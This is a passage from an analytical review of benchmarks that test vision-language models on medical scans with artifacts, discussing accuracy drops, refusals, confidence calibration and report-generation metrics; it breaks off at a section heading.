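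The paper gives InternVL-3's clean CT accuracy as 75.71% in the main table but 78.57% in the supplement, a difference of eight questions. The drop under missing views is 11.42 points by the first table and 10.71 by the second, so the conclusion is the same. The low-dose drop depends more on the baseline. It is 7.14 points measured from 78.57%, but would be only 4.28 from 75.71%. The ROUGE scores in the two tables are practically identical, so the discrepancy is more likely to come from a different way of scoring the fixed-option answers than from a fresh run of the model.

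#### Free-text answers

Missing views lowered the ROUGE scores of all five models, including the two that hardly lost any accuracy. GPT-5-Mini lost 13% of its score, Lingshu 20% and InternVL-3 34%. Fixed-option accuracy may understate the damage, because a model can still answer "yes" correctly without the detail it would need to name an organ or describe a lesion.

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3 left out more of the reference answers' words under missing views, so their lower scores can't be due only to longer answers that perhaps mentioned the stripes, which would be less worrying. Xu and colleagues report recall, normally the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and extra words can't lower it. Recall fell from 45.88 to 33.17 for Qwen2.5-VL, a 28% loss, and from 40.23 to 25.89 for InternVL-3, a 36% loss. However, a correct answer in different words can also have low recall.

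Lingshu's free-text figures are harder to interpret because its clean ROUGE score on CT is 75.10 but its recall is only 10.87. ROUGE-1 usually combines recall with precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, into a score that cannot exceed twice the recall. Either the ROUGE column shows precision for this model or the two measures used different reference texts. Lingshu's drop of 15.32 is the largest in the table, but comparing the drop with Lingshu's other ROUGE scores is safer than comparing it with other models' scores.

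Lingshu's steady accuracy on CT might come from having seen SLAKE in training. But its accuracy on MRI fell 35 points under aliasing, so it evidently uses the image for many of the MRI questions rather than only recalling answers associated with their wording. Memory may still have helped on the CT questions, where the artifacts left the slices recognizable.

#### The ranking reverses on OmniMedVQA

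| Qwen2.5-VL on CT | SLAKE | OmniMedVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.48% | 54.68% |
| Drop under missing views | 13.63 | 6.90 |
| Drop under low dose | 7.57 | 11.58 |

Missing views did more harm than low dose on SLAKE, but the order was reversed on OmniMedVQA. The reported percentages are consistent with 406 CT questions for OmniMedVQA and 132 for SLAKE, which would make the repeat on OmniMedVQA the larger test. Differences in artifact strength, images or questions could explain the reversal, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

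Low dose, the more common fault in hospitals, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's scores by 8 to 12 points across the two question sets. A hospital would need to know the simulated dose to compare this drop with its own scans.

### Radiographs: movement and noise

Movement artifacts affected models unevenly on X-ray questions in RobustMed-Bench. GPT-4o-Mini's accuracy fell by 5.72 percentage points, or eight questions out of 140, and GPT-5-Mini answered three fewer questions correctly. Lingshu's accuracy stayed the same, while InternVL-3 answered one more question correctly.

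X-ray movement probably harms Qwen2.5-VL, although Xu and colleagues conclude that it caused no obvious decline in any of the three open models. In their own results, the model's accuracy fell from 88.89% to 80.56% on SLAKE and from 78.35% to 72.24% on OmniMedVQA. The SLAKE drop is weak evidence because it amounts to six questions out of 72, but the OmniMedVQA drop is consistent with 26 questions out of 425.

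Easy questions about the organ or the type of scan may explain the small effects in the other models, as Xu and colleagues suspect. Blurring along the edge of a rib could hide a fracture, but it won't stop a model from identifying a chest X-ray.

Cheng and colleagues found larger losses on chest X-rays than on MRI. Weak artifacts lowered average X-ray accuracy by about 6 points from 60.4% on clean films, a relative drop of 10.46%. Random noise was especially harmful, reducing BiomedCLIP's accuracy from 76.0% to 46.6%, which is no better than guessing on a set where half the images are normal. Weak noise had raised the same model's accuracy on brain MRI by 3 points, so results for one type of scan can't be assumed to apply to another.

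TorchIO spreads this noise evenly over the film, so the result doesn't measure the effect of real underexposure. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they set the artifact strengths in advance without measuring how far each weakly degraded image departed from its original. Noise that lowers a model's score by 29 points may be stronger than "weak" suggests. A radiologist's score on the same films would have shown whether they were still readable.

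The choice of X-rays also limits the test. The normal and pneumonia images come from children aged 1 to 5 at one medical center in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 images come from other public collections. If a model responds to differences between those collections, that could affect both its accuracy on clean images and how much its accuracy drops when artifacts are added.

#### False alarms on chest films

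On average, weak artifacts made models detect fewer diseased brain MRI scans but more diseased chest X-rays. Both Claude versions caught more disease on X-rays but still lost accuracy, probably because they mistook artifacts on normal X-rays for lesions. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray and pneumonia adds pale areas, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that artifacts that make the lungs paler push models toward a diagnosis of disease.

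If a hospital used a model to decide which scans a doctor reads first, poor image quality would cause more false alarms on chest X-rays. On brain MRI, the greater risk would be that the model gives low priority to a scan showing a tumor.

MedGemma called most scans normal even without artifacts, so it had little accuracy to lose. When it was prompted to reason step by step about chest films, its written reasoning contradicted its final answer in 20.4% of cases. Weak motion artifacts raised this to 42.7%. A score based only on the final answer would not reflect this increase, but a doctor reading the full response would probably notice the contradictions.

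### Refusals and Gemini's 36-point fall

The wording of a prompt can change the score as much as an artifact does. On chest X-rays with motion artifacts, GPT-4o detected 80.9% of diseased cases when the prompt asked only for a category, but 33.1% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning about the same images. Cheng and colleagues attribute declines of this kind to GPT-4o refusing more often, and they note that counting refusals as errors may understate what the model can do.

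The most dramatic result in MedFM-Robust is that Gemini-2.5-flash lost 36.1 points in question answering, or 54% of its clean accuracy, which implies a fall from about 67% to about 31%. The medical models lost less than 8 points, and Cui and colleagues say MedGemma had the smallest drops overall.

Gemini may have misread the degraded images, but its average accuracy is too low for that to be a complete explanation. The test has five severity levels, and images at the mildest level have an SSIM of at least 0.90. Suppose the average weights each level equally and every question has four options, as in the OmniMedVQA questions that Xu and colleagues used. If the mildest level had not reduced accuracy, the other four would have averaged about 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. So either barely degraded images also caused large losses, or something pushed accuracy below chance.

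Gemini's score of about 31% could be due to refusals or to answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Gemini would have scored about the same if it had failed to give a usable answer in 54% of cases and kept its accuracy on clean images in the rest. The project page gives no count of refusals or unreadable answers, so the cause is unclear. Anyone with the saved responses could find it by counting the usable answers at each severity level. Until someone does, the result is poor evidence that Gemini interprets images with artifacts less accurately than the other models do.

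MedGemma's stability also has to be judged alongside its accuracy on clean scans. In Cheng and colleagues' test, MedGemma gave the same answer to most scans, and a model that does this will look stable under any artifact. MedFM-Robust uses different questions, so MedGemma may have behaved differently there.

In MedFM-Robust, ordinary blur harmed question answering more than the medical artifacts did. But Cui and colleagues matched the degradations by SSIM, so their result compares blur and ghosting at equal similarity scores rather than at the strengths at which each occurs in a hospital.

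### Locating a structure

Cui and colleagues also tested visual grounding, in which a model marks the place in the image that a phrase describes. Models fine-tuned for this task lost more than 40 points. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

A large loss makes sense, since a model can name an organ from a rough impression but needs clear edges to mark its boundary. Some of the loss may be artificial, because the general degradations include rotation, scaling and translation, which all move the target. If the reference location wasn't moved to match, a model that correctly found the structure would lose points. These three changes can't explain the whole drop, because each image also went through at least nine other degradations.

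Cui and colleagues conclude that the form of the task determines robustness, but their comparison doesn't isolate the task, because the grounding models had LoRA fine-tuning and the question-answering models did not. LoRA may make a model more fragile. In their segmentation tests, models trained with LoRA lost 0.048 in overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, while models trained by adjusting all the weights lost 0.025. Testing grounding with both kinds of training would show how much of the 40 points is due to the task. Captioning scores barely changed for models without fine-tuning, but those scores measure word overlap.

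### Noticing that a scan is unreadable

When an artifact has destroyed the information in a scan, the best answer is that the image is too poor to judge. The models Cheng and colleagues tested seldom gave this answer, flagging poor quality in 19.4% of the MRI images with strong artifacts and 11.5% of the X-rays.

Detection rates differed greatly between models and artifacts. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of brain scans with strong noise and 82.5% of those with strong motion, while GPT-4o flagged 23.0% of the motion scans. Claude flagged none of the strongly rotated scans, but this failure is less serious because rotation leaves most of the anatomy readable. Including rotation and cropping lowers the average detection rate below that for noise and motion alone.

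The October 2024 version of Claude flagged 62.9% of scans with strong noise under an ordinary prompt and 5.1% when the prompt required a category. The paper reports the same 62.9%, with the same confidence interval, for strong motion, so one of the two figures may be an error. Either way, the drop to 5.1% is unsurprising because the required format did not allow a warning. Software that sorts thousands of scans often requires this kind of short answer, and it would work better with "unreadable" as a third option.

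Cheng and colleagues also tested images with real faults, but these were color photographs of the retina, not MRI, CT or X-ray images. They compared 100 good photographs with 100 poor but readable ones, and half of each group came from people with diabetic eye disease. Most models were less accurate on the poor photographs. MedGemma lost 41% of its accuracy and 77.5% of its specificity, so it called far fewer healthy eyes normal. Some of those errors may not have been false alarms, because complaints about image quality also counted as wrong answers. The good and poor photographs show different eyes, so some of the gap may come from harder cases. MedGemma still flagged 78% of the photographs that nobody could grade, the highest rate of the models tested.

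### Faults without a separate result

These studies give no clear figure for several faults that matter in hospitals. Xu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues did not test metal streaks. Cui and colleagues did, but the main drops they report combine metal streaks with the other degradations. The effect of a hip implant's streaks on answers about the surrounding tissue is therefore still unknown.

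Cheng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues rotated only the finished picture, rather than simulating a patient who stands at an angle to the detector. Cheng and colleagues found that even this rotation lowered performance in all their applications, probably because models train mostly on upright images.

Underexposure is only partly covered. RobustMed-Bench has no exposure fault, Cheng and colleagues used uniform noise, and MedFM-Robust doesn't define its exposure change. MedFM-Robust also lists scatter and MRI ghosting, but its main results don't report a separate drop for either. None of the three studies includes limited-angle CT.

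Cheng and colleagues point out that real scans can also have several faults at once. For example, a low-dose CT scan of a restless patient can have both noise and motion artifacts in the same slice. Adding the performance drops measured for each fault separately could overstate the harm if both faults cause errors on the same questions, or understate it if a model can handle either fault alone but not both together.

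## Which artifact families hurt most, and whether confidence follows accuracy

MedQ-Deg, released in March 2026, is much larger than the other question-answering benchmarks for degraded scans, and it also measures how consistently models answer. It has 4,306 clean questions, according to the *Benchmark Construction* page on uni-medical's project site. Liu and colleagues added 20,588 degraded versions, for a total of 24,894. The degradations are of 18 types and cover seven kinds of image: MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound, endoscopy, photographs of skin, and microscope slides of tissue.

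The 40 models tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current flagship models.

### Artifacts, motion, noise, blur and intensity

Liu and colleagues sort the degradations into five families. The table gives averages over all 40 models and both severity levels, L1 (milder) and L2 (harsher).

| Family | What it contains | Accuracy | Drop (points) |
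|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Limited-angle and sparse-view CT (54%), MRI bias fields, undersampling and ghosting (37%), faults on tissue slides (9%) | 54.2% | 5.4 |
| Motion | Rotation of the whole picture (91%), sideways or vertical shifts (9%) | 59.8% | 4.6 |
| Noise | Gaussian noise (71%), low-dose CT noise (29%) | 57.1% | 3.2 |
| Blur and low resolution | Low resolution (46%), motion blur (43%), Gaussian blur (7%), bubbles on tissue slides (4%) | 59.2% | 3.0 |
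| Intensity | Changes in brightness, gamma and contrast | 63.5% | 2.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models are especially vulnerable to faults specific to medical imaging, because those faults don't occur in the ordinary photographs most models train on. The artifact family fits this explanation, but the second most harmful family, motion, doesn't, because it contains only rotated and shifted pictures, and photographs can be tilted too. Low-dose CT noise is specific to medical imaging, but it is grouped into the noise family, where Gaussian noise outnumbers it by more than two to one. A cleaner test would add Gaussian noise and low-dose noise to the same CT slices and compare the drops.

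The families also use different questions, which may explain some of the difference in drops. Adding each drop to the accuracy on degraded images gives the clean baseline, which ranges from 59.6% for the artifact family to 65.5% for the intensity family. The artifact family's questions were therefore harder even with clean images.

### MRI, CT and X-ray separately

Liu and colleagues plot results by imaging type in radar charts and by degradation in heatmaps, but give no table of numbers. The pooled results include skin photographs, endoscopy and tissue slides, so they don't give the drop for radiology alone.

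The artifact family comes closest to a radiology-only result, since 91% of its cases are CT or MRI. Its overall drop is 5.4 points. That implies an average drop of about 5.9 points on CT and MRI if there was no drop on the tissue slides, or about 4.4 if the drop on the slides was 15. The radiology figure is therefore probably between 4 and 6 points.

More than half of that family is CT with missing views or missing angles, which ordinary hospital scanners rarely produce. MRI ghosting, a much more common fault, makes up only 7%. A hospital with restless patients and standard equipment can't tell from the family's results whether its own scans would cause a larger or smaller drop than average.

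There isn't even an approximate figure for X-rays, because they appear only in the four artifact families that cover every kind of image, and Liu and colleagues don't list how many cases each kind contributes. The MedQ-Deg website shows an "X-ray Motion Blur" category, but the paper's counts don't include it.

### A cliff of six points

Liu and colleagues call the steeper loss at L2 a "cliff effect" and a "catastrophic collapse." Averaged across their per-model scores, accuracy falls from 61.5% on clean images to 60.4% at L1 and 55.7% at L2, drops of 1.2 and 5.8 points. The average drop across the five artifact families and both levels is 3.6 points.

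Accuracy falls about four times as far between L1 and L2 as between clean images and L1. But a loss of 5.8 points means a model gets about one more question wrong in every 17, which isn't a collapse. Gemma-3-27B had the worst result, falling from 61.0% to 52.5%.

Some faults may cause larger losses than the average. If the artifact family's drop splits between the two levels in the same proportion as the overall drop, it would be about 9 points at L2. Limited-angle CT could cause an even larger drop, offset in the average by mild faults such as bias fields.

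The L1 drops are too small to support firm conclusions about individual models. If 12% of a model's answers changed between right and wrong, the 95% margin of error over 4,306 questions would be about 1 point. Each question has about five degraded versions, but these reduce the error less than the same number of separate questions would. Three models scored slightly higher at L1 than on clean images. One was GPT-4.1, whose published scores are exactly 66.00%, 66.50% and 62.00%. Such round numbers would be unlikely over thousands of questions, so Liu and colleagues may have tested it on a smaller sample.

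### Commercial, open and medical models

The three groups of models lost almost the same amount, as averages of the per-model scores show.

| Group | Models | Clean accuracy | Drop at L1 | Drop at L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 9 | 65.9% | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Open, general-purpose | 21 | 58.6% | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Medical | 10 | 63.7% | 1.2 | 5.8 |

Medical training did not visibly protect models against artifacts. Losses varied much more within the medical group than between groups, with HealthGPT-L losing 3.5 points at L2 and Lingshu-7B losing 8.3. On rotated and shifted images, medical models lost 5.3 points, slightly more than the 4.3 lost by each of the other two groups, perhaps because they had learned from scans that were nearly always upright.

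These results conflict with MedFM-Robust, where Cui and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-flash lost 54% of its accuracy and medical models lost far less. In MedQ-Deg, the same model lost 8% of its accuracy at L2. The two benchmarks use different images and severity scales, but a gap this large makes it more likely that refusals or unreadable answers caused much of the drop in MedFM-Robust. For MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues instructed models to answer with a single letter, which makes both problems less likely.

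#### Less room to fall

As on Bench-C, a model can lose few points simply because its clean score was low. The next table compares the ten models with the highest clean accuracy with the ten with the lowest. The last column is calculated as if every question had four options.

| Models | Clean accuracy | Drop at L2 | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest | 70.9% | 6.6 | 9% | 14% |
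| Ten lowest | 50.4% | 5.6 | 11% | 22% |

The weaker models lost fewer points but a larger share of their margin above chance. Janus-Pro-7B had the second-lowest accuracy on clean images and the smallest drop of all 40 models, 3.1 points. On the same assumption, that drop was 15% of its margin above chance, slightly more than the average for the top ten, so calling it the most robust model would be misleading.

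### Anatomy against treatment

Liu and colleagues divide the questions into six tasks. The accuracies below are for degraded images, and the drops are averages over all 40 models.

| Task | Commercial | Open | Medical | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical understanding | 64.5% | 61.1% | 66.8% | 3.4 |
| Anatomical recognition | 62.3% | 47.8% | 51.9% | 4.5 |
| Imaging perception | 29.7% | 28.6% | 30.7% | 2.7 |
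| Basic science | 48.4% | 19.3% | 20.9% | 3.2 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 43.7% | 22.5% | 28.6% | 2.2 |
| Treatment | 46.8% | 10.5% | 14.8% | Under 2 |

"Clinical understanding" consists almost entirely of questions about which disease an image shows. It accounts for 64% of the degraded cases, so it largely determines the overall results.

Anatomical recognition dropped the most and treatment the least. Liu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to artifacts depends on how much visual detail a question requires. This makes sense for anatomy, where a model may have to distinguish neighboring structures with similar brightness.

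Accuracy on treatment questions dropped only slightly because most models already scored poorly on them. On degraded images, 20 of the 21 open general-purpose models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing if each question had five options. Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL scored 0% both before and after degradation, so their measured drop was zero. Random guessing would almost never produce zero correct answers, so these models may have failed to give a readable letter, which the scoring program counts as an error.

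GPT-5's accuracy on treatment questions could have fallen much further, but it dropped by only 2.3 points, to 78.8%. However, the published treatment scores are all consistent with just 52 cases, of which GPT-5 got 41 right, so 2.3 points is about one answer. The treatment questions probably come from *MedXpertQA*, a collection that Zuo, Qu and colleagues describe as expert-level exam questions with "rich clinical information." A model can sometimes choose a treatment from the patient's history without the scan, as Gu and colleagues found with similar exam questions. Liu and colleagues' reviewers were supposed to remove questions that the text alone could answer, but testing the models without the images would be a better check.

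The tasks with few cases also affect the rankings. Liu and colleagues weight all six tasks equally in their average, so basic science, diagnostic reasoning and treatment make up half of the score but only 3% of the cases. GPT-5 leads on that average with 64.5%, compared with 39.3% for InternVL3-78B, but InternVL3-78B ranks first over all cases. The ranking over all cases is more useful for a hospital that mainly wants to know which disease a scan shows.

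### Confidence as agreement

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model found a liver lesion on a clean CT slice. When they simulated missing views, the model missed the lesion, though it was still visible, and appeared about as confident as before. To measure confidence across the benchmark, they asked each model every question ten times at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They counted a model as confident if it kept giving the same answer.

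Let p be the share of the ten answers that went to each option, and K the number of options. The formulas are:

H = −(sum over the options of p × log p)

C = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when they all agree and log K when they split evenly among the K options. The confidence C therefore runs from 1 for complete agreement to 0 for an even split. If a model answers a four-option question with option B eight times and option C twice, H is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50. Since ln 4 is 1.39, the confidence is 1 − 0.50/1.39 = 0.64.

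| Split of ten answers | Confidence with four options | Confidence with two options |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9–1 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 8–2 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

An 8–2 split gives 0.64 on a four-option question but 0.28 on a yes-or-no question, so the average depends partly on how many options the questions have.

Calibration shift is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy, and Liu and colleagues interpret a positive value as overconfidence. But the confidence score, C, isn't a probability of being right, so a shift of zero doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right 25% of the time, and its average confidence would be about 0.12 because ten random answers rarely split evenly. Its shift of −0.13 would count as underconfidence, even though low confidence is appropriate for a model that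 is guessing.

Confidence and shift also depend on the temperature, even though lowering it from 1.0 to 0 doesn't change the information the model has about the scan. At 0, a model normally gives the same answer every time, so its confidence is 1 on every question and its shift equals its error rate.

### Why overconfidence rises almost automatically

Liu and colleagues report that every model had a positive calibration shift and that the shift grew from L0 to L2. They call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect," after the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. They count a model as showing the effect if its accuracy falls from L0 to L2 while its calibration shift stays the same or rises.

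If average confidence stays at 0.80 while accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.60, the shift rises from 0.15 to 0.20 only because the model got more questions wrong. If confidence instead falls to 0.76, the shift is 0.16, so the model still shows the effect even though its answers became less consistent. It avoids the label only if its confidence falls by more than its accuracy.

Subtracting accuracy from confidence also helps explain why weaker models are more overconfident than stronger ones. If two models both have an average confidence of 0.80 but accuracies of 0.70 and 0.45, their shifts are 0.10 and 0.35. Liu and colleagues plot confidence and shift but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to check how much each model's confidence changed.

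If confidence stayed nearly flat, as they describe, that is still a useful finding. It would mean that a hospital couldn't detect a drop in accuracy by watching a model's average agreement with itself. It wouldn't show that agreement is useless for individual scans. Take two models that are each right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.80:

- The first has a confidence of 1.00 whenever it is right and 0.50 whenever it is wrong.
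- The second has a confidence of 0.80 on every question.

Both models have a calibration shift of 0.20. A doctor could catch every error of the first model by checking its low-confidence answers, but the second model's confidence would not help. A tester can distinguish the two by calculating an AUC for confidence, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first model would score 1.0 and the second 0.5, which is chance.

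### Asking the model how sure it is

Most users would see only one answer, perhaps with a statement such as "90% confident." That stated confidence can differ considerably from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A model could write "90%" each time while switching between two diagnoses, or write "50%" each time while giving the same diagnosis in all ten answers.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, and compared each model's stated confidence with the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer. For one of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 image conditions. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.03. By MedQ-Deg's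 formula, its calibration shift would rise from about −0.09 to 0.65, almost entirely because accuracy fell.

Under milder degradation, the word probabilities were better than stated confidence at identifying wrong answers. With strong glare, their AUC was 0.91, against 0.69. Many of the other comparisons rest on very few errors. On clean images, Ferdous reports 0.92 against 0.49, but the model was 99% accurate on 100 photographs, so it made only one mistake. In severe low light, where the model made many mistakes, neither measure worked well (0.62 and 0.68).

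Larger models have shown a similar pattern. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on everyday images with noise, blur or JPEG compression. On 36 easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the corruption got worse, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. On 29 harder questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly. The models sometimes refused to answer when an image was badly distorted, and refusals counted as neither right nor wrong. GPT-4 Vision refused blurred images most often and had the smallest calibration error on them, though it did best on the other corruptions too.

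These results come from old or small models tested on ordinary photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about medical scans. Medical training can also distort stated confidence. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) examines medical models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards some of a model's sampled answers over others. When training rewards stated confidence along with the answer, the confidence can drift toward 0% or 100%. The paper instead estimates confidence from the model's internal states and tests whether that estimate responds to the relevant visual evidence.

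A model may also fail to lower its confidence because it doesn't recognize that an image is poor. In uni-medical's *MedQ-Bench*, which tests how well models judge medical image quality, GPT-5 scored highest of 14 models on questions about visible quality. It got 69%, while human experts got 82.5%.

MedQ-Deg can't show whether its 40 models would have expressed doubt, because the prompt allowed only a letter as an answer. A tester could repeat the clean and degraded runs with a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence percentage, and allows "unreadable" as a reply. Comparing average confidence, accuracy and the confidence AUC between the two runs would show whether the model became less sure, and whether its confidence fell on the questions it got wrong.

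## How report generation degrades on poor images

Testers measure whether an artifact made a report worse by scoring the model's draft against the radiologist's report. Some scores count shared words and others count shared medical findings, and a report can get worse on one kind of score but not the other.

### What the scores count

BLEU measures how much of the draft's wording also appears in the reference report. BLEU-1 counts single words, and BLEU-4 combines runs of one to four words. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in the reference, and a draft shorter than the reference loses points. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. CIDEr also compares runs of words but gives less weight to those that appear in many reports, so a rare finding counts for more than "the lungs are clear."

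Clinical measures extract the findings first. CheXbert, a text classifier, checks each report for 14 labels, such as fracture and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). CheXbert F1 combines precision and recall, counted here over labels instead of words. RadGraph F1 compares the body parts and observations in the two texts and the relations between them. GREEN uses a language model to match findings and count clinically significant errors of six kinds. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives the formula:

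GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

In the following invented example, a model reproduces the radiologist's report exactly from a clean film, then writes a new draft from a noisy copy.

- Radiologist's report: "The heart is normal in size. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. The lungs are clear."
- Draft from the noisy copy: "The heart is normal in size. There is no pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. The lungs are clear."

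| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.84 | 16 of the draft's 17 words match, and the draft is slightly short |
| BLEU-4 | 0.74 | A few longer runs of words no longer match |
| ROUGE-L | 0.89 | 16 words appear in the same order in both texts |
| GREEN | 0.75 | Three normal statements match, and there is one significant error |
| CheXbert F1, abnormal labels only | 0 | The only abnormal label is missing |

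The generated report now omits the patient's one abnormal finding but keeps most of its word overlap with the reference report. Its GREEN score also stays fairly high, assuming GREEN's language model counts normal statements as matched findings. *DiffVP* (2026) notes that reports with opposite diagnoses can have similar word-overlap scores.

A report can score well on word overlap without identifying disease. In *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) wrote one normal chest X-ray report and used it for every patient in a public collection. It scored 0.357 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, while the best model they compared scored 0.380. When they used the reports to detect disease, the fixed text had an AUC of 0.500, no better than chance. Its word overlap was high because about 76% of the sentences in that collection describe nothing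 abnormal.

Those models are old, but newer measures have the same weakness. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed "normal template" with current models on several datasets. On CT-RATE, a chest CT dataset, the template ranked first of 12 methods by ROUGE-L, RadGraph F1 and GREEN, but last by CheXbert F1.

CheXbert F1 is therefore the safest of these metrics for detecting when a report omits disease, but it also misses some errors. *GREEN* (2024), the paper that introduced the GREEN score, points out that CheXbert's 14 labels cover only common chest X-ray findings. The labels also ignore detail, so moving an effusion from the left lung to the right doesn't lower a draft's score.

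Corbière and colleagues' method matches findings one by one and counts the significant errors in each report. It suits an artifact test because it separates missed findings from unsupported ones. Noise that hides disease should increase missed findings, and a ghosting artifact that looks like disease should increase unsupported ones. Three radiologists checked the method's decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but they agreed with only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings.

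### Stable captions in MedFM-Robust

Cui and colleagues also used their benchmark of 40 perturbations to test five models on captioning 500 images from ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images with captions from medical articles. No perturbation lowered BLEU by more than 0.025 on its scale from 0 to 1. The models lost less than 7% of their scores on clean images, and MedGemma had the smallest drop, 0.013. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions depend on high-level content that survives noise and blur.

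This is plausible, since a model can still recognize an abdominal CT in a grainy picture. But the score would also be stable if the model wrote typical captions whatever the image, or if its captions lost important findings and the measure was insensitive to the loss. In the invented example, losing the effusion, the main finding, lowered BLEU-1 by 0.16 points. If an artifact did this to one report in ten and left the rest unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.016, and the artifact could still be judged harmless by the standard of this result.

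A tester can tell these cases apart by giving the model another patient's image and scoring the new text against the original reference.

| Reason for the stable score | Score with the swapped image | Findings in the text with the swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| The model is robust | Falls clearly | Change |
| The model writes typical text | Hardly changes | Hardly change |
| The measure is insensitive | Hardly changes | Change |

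Cui and colleagues report no tests with swapped or blank images, so their result can't show which explanation is right. They list CIDEr among their captioning measures but use BLEU to calculate the drop. Reporting the drop in CIDEr would also be useful, because CIDEr gives less credit for stock phrases.

#### Choosing the replacement image

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) used swaps to test yes-or-no questions about chest films. Whenever LLaVA-Med-7B gave an answer, it was "yes", so an artifact could not have lowered its accuracy unless it stopped the model from answering. MedFM-Robust also includes LLaVA-Med, although captioning is a different task from answering yes-or-no questions.

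Each film was swapped for two others, one with the same answer to the question and one with the opposite answer. Gemma-4-26B changed 22% of its correct answers after the same-answer swap and 54% after the opposite-answer swap, so its answers depended partly on the disease. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 14% after the same-answer swap and 15% after the opposite-answer swap. Its answers varied with the image but not with the disease, which a single random swap might not have revealed.

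For reports, the replacement image should also come from a patient with different findings. A blank image is easier to make, but the results are harder to interpret because the model may be reacting to the missing scan. When Gemma received no image, it refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present. When other models that normally used the film were shown pure noise, every answer they gave to such questions was "no".

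Some report generators write text that the scan doesn't support. Corbière and colleagues found that CT-CHAT, a chest CT model, reported partial lung collapse in 57% of scans where the radiologist had mentioned it and 49% of those where the radiologist hadn't. Another model, Merlin, described a hysterectomy in 86% of scans whose reference report described a prostate.

The normal template is a useful second baseline. On MIMIC-CXR it averaged 2.53 significant errors per report, and only three of ten chest X-ray models did better, the best with 2.08. On CT, 38 of 41 combinations of model and collection did worse than the template. Many of these models report more false findings than correct ones. An artifact that made such a model write blander, more normal reports could lower its error count and be mistaken for an improvement.

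### A benchmark of poor chest films

The most direct evidence on report generation comes from real films. Zhu and colleagues, who collected the 100 pairs of poor and repeated films from MIMIC-CXR, also graded the quality of films throughout that collection. They gave each chest film to Qwen-VL-30B, a general vision-language model, along with the film's deviation index and four automatic image-quality scores. They prompted the model to apply European quality criteria for radiographs and grade the film as standard, mildly suboptimal or severely suboptimal.

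Zhu and colleagues tested the system on the 100 pairs and report 99% consistency. But they counted a pair as consistent if the poor film's grade was equal to or lower than the repeated film's, so a system that gave every film the same grade would score 100%. The result shows only that the system rarely graded the poor film higher. The share of pairs in which it graded the poor film strictly lower would be much more informative.

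The benchmark takes its poor films from the two lower grades, with 515 mild and 514 severe test images. Its standard group has 1,780 frontal films taken on stationary machines. Each model received one frontal film, with no earlier scans or patient history. The table shows the results for R2GenGPT, which connects an image encoder to a language model.

| Measure | Standard | Mildly suboptimal | Severely suboptimal |
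|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.265 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.279 | 0.255 | 0.269 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.275 |

Zhu and colleagues' figures don't support their description of consistent declines as image quality worsens. BLEU-4 is about a quarter lower on both the mild and severe groups of poor films than on standard ones. But the severe films score slightly better than the mild ones on the first three measures, and CheXbert F1 is no lower on severe films than on standard ones.

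Other models show a similar split. For a version of Qwen3-VL-4B that the researchers fine-tuned on radiology reports, RadGraph F1 fell from 0.271 on standard films to 0.250 on severe ones, while CheXbert F1 rose from 0.252 to 0.274. GPT-5.2's CheXbert F1 was 0.185 on standard films, 0.197 on intermediate ones and 0.177 on severe ones. Even on standard films, its reports shared almost no four-word phrases with the references (BLEU-4 of 0.006), which left little room for BLEU-4 to fall.

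### Poorer films come from sicker patients

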